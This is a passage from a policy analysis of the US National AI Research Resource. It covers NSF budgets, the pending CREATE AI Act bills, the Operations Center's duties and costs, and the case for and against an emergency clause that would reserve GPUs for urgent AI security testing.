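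- Fiscal 2026: The president asked for $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 56.9 per cent. NSF nonetheless told Congress that it would keep supporting the pilot as a "proof of concept" for a full NAIRR. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.
- Fiscal 2027: The president asked for $3.96 billion, which AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* puts at 54.7 per cent below the 2026 level.

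Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president requested for 2026, so it may reject the request for 2027 too. But NSF can't easily make long commitments, such as paying for a centre's emergency staff in 2029, when its budget might halve before then.

According to a second-hand account in June 2026, an article in HPCwire, a supercomputing news site, reported a doubling and $400 million more for NAIRR. This is unconfirmed, and planners should not rely on it. An extra $400 million a year would bring NAIRR close to the Task Force's full design and take a tenth of the president's requested NSF budget. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from AAU, an association of research universities, puts NSF's yearly spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million, of which the NAIRR pilot is only one part.

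### A programme without its own law

The 2020 Act ordered only a study of the resource. The pilot was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Later that year, an NSF spokesman said the pilot was still operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot presumably survived because NSF funded it from its own budget under its general power to fund research, and the revocation affected neither.

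Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF kept the pilot running while it prepared a permanent version. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a lasting operations capability, and NSF cited the plan when it invited bids to run the Operations Center. The plan shows the administration's support for a programme that began under President Biden. But it is a policy document, so a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's 2023 order.

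The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis. A Senate committee approved an earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). Its sponsors told the February 2024 hearing that they hoped for progress that year, but the bill lapsed without becoming law. Four senators from both parties introduced the current Senate bill, S.4441, on 29 April 2026.

The House bill, H.R.2385, has advanced further. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in March 2025, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 after adopting a substitute text. Members also added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) dates the vote to 25 June 2026 and lists 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors.

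The bill then became part of a larger negotiation. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), which lists NAIRR as section 423. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider the draft if it had stayed a single bill. Its sponsors instead split it into 11 bills. None of the bills that the Science Committee approved had reached the House floor by 17 September, although Obernolte thought the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

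On 24 November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most of the House bill's sponsors are Democrats, so a new version would probably find support, but its sponsors would have to start again.

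### What the Senate bill would permit

Under the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), NSF would have a year to establish NAIRR and would run it through a management office inside its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. NAIRR's purposes would be to advance AI research, including research that uses AI, and to develop AI skills in the US workforce. The bill contains no emergency clause and authorises no specific sum. Its security provisions aim to protect research from foreign interference, and they exclude anyone who works for, or is authorised to act for, certain foreign governments.

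Several provisions would still matter in an emergency:

- Federal employees could use NAIRR if they had "a demonstrable mission-need", even if they were not researchers. This would cover CAISI staff who needed to test a dangerous model, and the same rule applies to federally funded research centres.
- Researchers at a non-profit hospital could qualify, but its ordinary security staff might not, because the mission-need rule doesn't extend to non-profits.
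- State agencies, which can apply to the pilot today, are missing from the bill's list of eligible organisations. The directors of NSF and the White House science office would have to approve them.
- The head of the management office would write the application process. Nothing in the bill prevents that person from creating an urgent route.
- The bill encourages open-source software but doesn't require users to publish their findings. NSF could therefore relax the pilot's publication rule for an urgent project without going back to Congress.

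The office could also charge some users what their computing costs, keep the money and spend it on NAIRR. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, CAISI's hypothetical day on 480 GPUs would cost about $35,000, which NSF could use to buy replacement time for the researchers whose work had stopped. The fee rules require that NAIRR's primary purpose remain research. Occasional emergency use would meet that requirement, but permanently reserving a third of the GPUs might not.

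The House and Senate bills may differ on who is in charge. According to PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, the House bill as introduced gave governance, security and performance oversight to a steering subcommittee chaired by the White House science office. The Senate bill has no such body. The House Science Committee has since replaced the House bill's original text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), so the arrangement may have changed. A White House chair could bring agencies together quickly in an emergency, but could also put more political pressure on a research programme.

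A separate section of the June draft came closer to emergency work. It would have created testbeds for assessing AI systems' security, coordinated by officials including the Energy secretary, the head of NIST and the director of NSF. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) lists autonomous hacking, chemical and biological threats, and threats to critical infrastructure among the priorities. If Congress creates these testbeds, they might suit urgent security tests better than NAIRR would, and NAIRR could supply extra GPUs and researchers.

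### What the Operations Center must do

In September 2025, NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF 25-546), a call for bids to run the Operations Center. The winner would set up NAIRR's management, build its portal, and work with the teams running the pilot before taking over their functions. San Diego won the award, worth $35 million over five years.

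The call bars the Operations Center from using the money to carry out research projects, buy or run the supercomputers that researchers use, or hold competitions to fund new resources. The award therefore gives the center no GPUs to release.

The call does not include crisis response among the Operations Center's duties, and neither Bruch nor NSF mentions it in announcing the award. Two of the listed duties, tracking which resources are available and setting security requirements for users and providers, would still help in an emergency. The Operations Center's leaders must also have cybersecurity experience. With a little more work, the Operations Center could produce a daily list of available GPUs and the person to phone at each centre.

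NSF could add an emergency role while the Operations Center is writing its plans. If the deadlines run from the announcement on 1 September 2026, the main ones are as follows.

| Deadline | What the Operations Center owes NSF |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A detailed plan for its first two years |
| March 2027 | A plan for measuring its results |
| September 2027 | The new portal, and a plan for allocating computing and supporting users |
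| September 2028 | The finished handover from the pilot, followed by an NSF performance review |

The best place for an emergency procedure would be the plan for allocating computing. NSF's call allows this plan to propose "new, enhanced, or differently focused operational areas", so the procedure would fit the terms of the award. The call requires at least six months for any handover after NSF approves the plan. If approval took three months, the procedure would be ready in about June 2028. NSF and the centres could agree on an interim arrangement much sooner.

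### The price of an emergency role

The table compares the Operations Center's budget with the costs in the 2021 reserve plan. The fourth row is my own estimate, based on a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | $7 million |
| Programme office for the reserve | $2 million |
| Software platform for the reserve | $2 million |
| 272 more GPUs, or 20 per cent of NAIRR's H100s | About $7.1 million |
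| 20 per cent more capacity for a NAIRR of the size the Task Force proposed | $75 million |

An office like the reserve's would take 29 per cent of the Operations Center's money, and the office and platform together would take 57 per cent. To add them, NSF would need more money or would have to cut the portal, training and user support. NSF could afford a smaller start. Two staff members and one exercise a year might cost $600,000, about 9 per cent of the award, and could produce contact lists, ready accounts and draft agreements.

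At NAIRR's present size, the spare GPUs would cost about as much each year as the whole Operations Center. NSF would have to pay for them through the computing centres or a cloud company, because the Operations Center is not allowed to buy them.

### Two changes before the end of 2027

NSF's $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, announced in August 2026, offers a chance to settle the terms for emergency use early. The hubs will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies to widen access to computing, and the Operations Center will coordinate with them. NSF says the programme follows recommendations in a July report by Michael Kratsios, who helped launch the COVID-19 computing consortium in 2020.

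Putting a condition in a new award is easier than changing an old one. Before signing an award, NSF could ask the hub how many GPUs it would release in an emergency, and how quickly. A state that had helped pay for a machine might reasonably want first use of it if the state's hospitals or power companies were under attack. The agreement would need to cover that case, because a national AI emergency would probably affect several states at once.

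The other change concerns ACCESS, whose current award is due to end in 2027 (Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026). ACCESS's procedures for accounts and reservations would be useful to an emergency team, but any agreement that relies on them should state what happens if NSF replaces them.

The machines can keep running after the ACCESS award ends, because the centres that run them have separate awards. But staff could be learning new systems while the Operations Center is moving the pilot's users to its portal. If an emergency happened in late 2027, an expert responder might therefore have an expired ACCESS account and no NAIRR account. NSF could avoid this by asking the centres to keep responders' accounts open throughout the change.

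### Requests and orders

An official can ask anyone for help, but an order is enforceable only if a law, a contract or the terms of an award support it. The difference would matter if a centre had to stop hundreds of researchers' computing jobs, or if a company's lawyers advised it to wait. It might not matter on the first day of a serious emergency, when most people would want to help.

| Part of NAIRR | Who can decide now | What would make a commitment enforceable |
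|---|---|---|
| University machines | The centres, within their award terms | A condition stating the number of GPUs and the deadline |
| Operations Center staff | San Diego and Texas, under NSF's oversight | An emergency duty in the plans that NSF approves |
| Argonne's AI Testbed and other Energy Department machines | The Energy Department | A written agreement between the department and NSF |
| Company credits and models | Each company | A paid contract, or a law that applies to the company |

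NSF funds the Operations Center through a cooperative agreement, which gives it more influence than an ordinary grant would because the agency stays involved in the work. NSF reviews the plans and milestones, and can reduce later funding if it is dissatisfied. This gives San Diego and Texas a strong reason to cooperate, but NSF could not use a review in September 2028 to make anyone release GPUs immediately in an emergency.

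NSF warns applicants that only its grants and agreements officers can commit the agency or authorise spending. A programme officer who called a computing centre at night could therefore ask for help but not guarantee that NSF would cover the cost. NSF could solve this by keeping a grants officer on call with an agreement ready to sign and a spending limit already approved.

The Energy Department can act faster on its own machines because it doesn't need another agency's consent. But it kept Summit running for extra months voluntarily to help NAIRR, and the Oak Ridge official said only that the department could do something similar again if there was enough interest and support.

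Companies' gifts are voluntary, and if a company withholds one, NSF's most obvious remedy is to complain. NSF might instead buy a guaranteed number of GPUs from a cloud company, which would make the promise enforceable but cost much more than using donated credits. A proposed law, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped would get a House committee hearing in November, would require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Its reporting rules could give investigators facts that they could not get from more computing power.

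The president could order NSF and the Energy Department to treat a request as urgent. The order would bind the agencies but would not by itself require a university or company to give up its GPUs. Some emergency laws might give the government that power. The Federation of American Scientists recommends reviewing these laws, and the review would be better done before a crisis.

### The argument over an emergency clause

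Congress could add a short clause to the CREATE AI Act letting a named official activate NAIRR's emergency role. A centre director could then point to the law when researchers asked why their computing jobs had stopped. NSF would know which costs it could cover, and Congress could fund exercises and spare GPUs. The emergency role is close to NSF's existing purpose, which by law includes securing the national defence as well as promoting science. Senator Todd Young, one of the bill's sponsors, already presents NAIRR as important to national security.

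At the February 2024 hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested reserving part of NAIRR for a few large projects each year, chosen by a consortium. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge agreed and cited the COVID-19 consortium as a model. They were discussing research, but the idea resembles setting aside part of NAIRR for urgent needs, because an emergency team would also need many GPUs for one problem.

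One argument against an emergency clause is that it could make the bill harder to pass. Congress has considered versions of the bill since 2023 without passing one, and the version that a committee approved unanimously was about research and education. Adding an emergency clause might also send it to the committees that oversee homeland security or the armed forces. The Great American AI Act's sponsors split up their draft because it would have gone to so many committees. Supporters of NAIRR could reasonably prefer a permanent programme without an emergency role to a bill that fails.

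Another reason for caution is that the Senate bill provides no money, so NSF would have to pay for any new duty out of its existing budget. Researchers are already competing harder for that budget. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about a fifth fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, although its total funding held steady, and that the share of successful applications fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Researchers whose applications had failed might resent NSF spending money on GPUs reserved for an emergency that might never happen.

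The most serious objection is the threat to academic independence. An official with broad emergency powers could choose what university computers work on, or keep an embarrassing finding secret. Researchers have recent reasons to worry about political control. Government Executive reports that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. The cancelled work included studies of how to detect deepfakes. An administration willing to do this might use a loosely written emergency clause for other purposes.

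But leaving out the clause would not prevent political pressure. In a crisis, the White House would probably call NSF and the computing centres anyway, and no law would limit how much computing it could ask for or for how long. A narrow clause could protect researchers by setting those limits in advance. For example, it could let the government use at most 40 per cent of NAIRR's H100s for seven days, which is enough for CAISI's 480-GPU test. Using the full allowance would take about 91,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8 per cent of what the H100s can supply in a year.

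The clause could also require NSF to replace the lost computing time, which would cost about $274,000 for the full seven days at $3 per GPU-hour. Any extension would need approval from a second official outside the agency that made the request. Researchers could refuse to take part without losing their allocations, and NSF would publish an account of the emergency in the annual report that the Senate bill already requires. These limits would make the clause harder to misuse, though a determined administration might still get around them.

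I think NSF should begin with its awards and leave the CREATE AI Act alone for now. It could offer the centres a voluntary emergency agreement with the same limits, test it in an exercise, and include it in new awards if it worked. This would not put the bill at risk and would show what an emergency role costs. NSF would have to go to Congress eventually, because an agreement with the centres can't provide new money or make a company hand over its logs.
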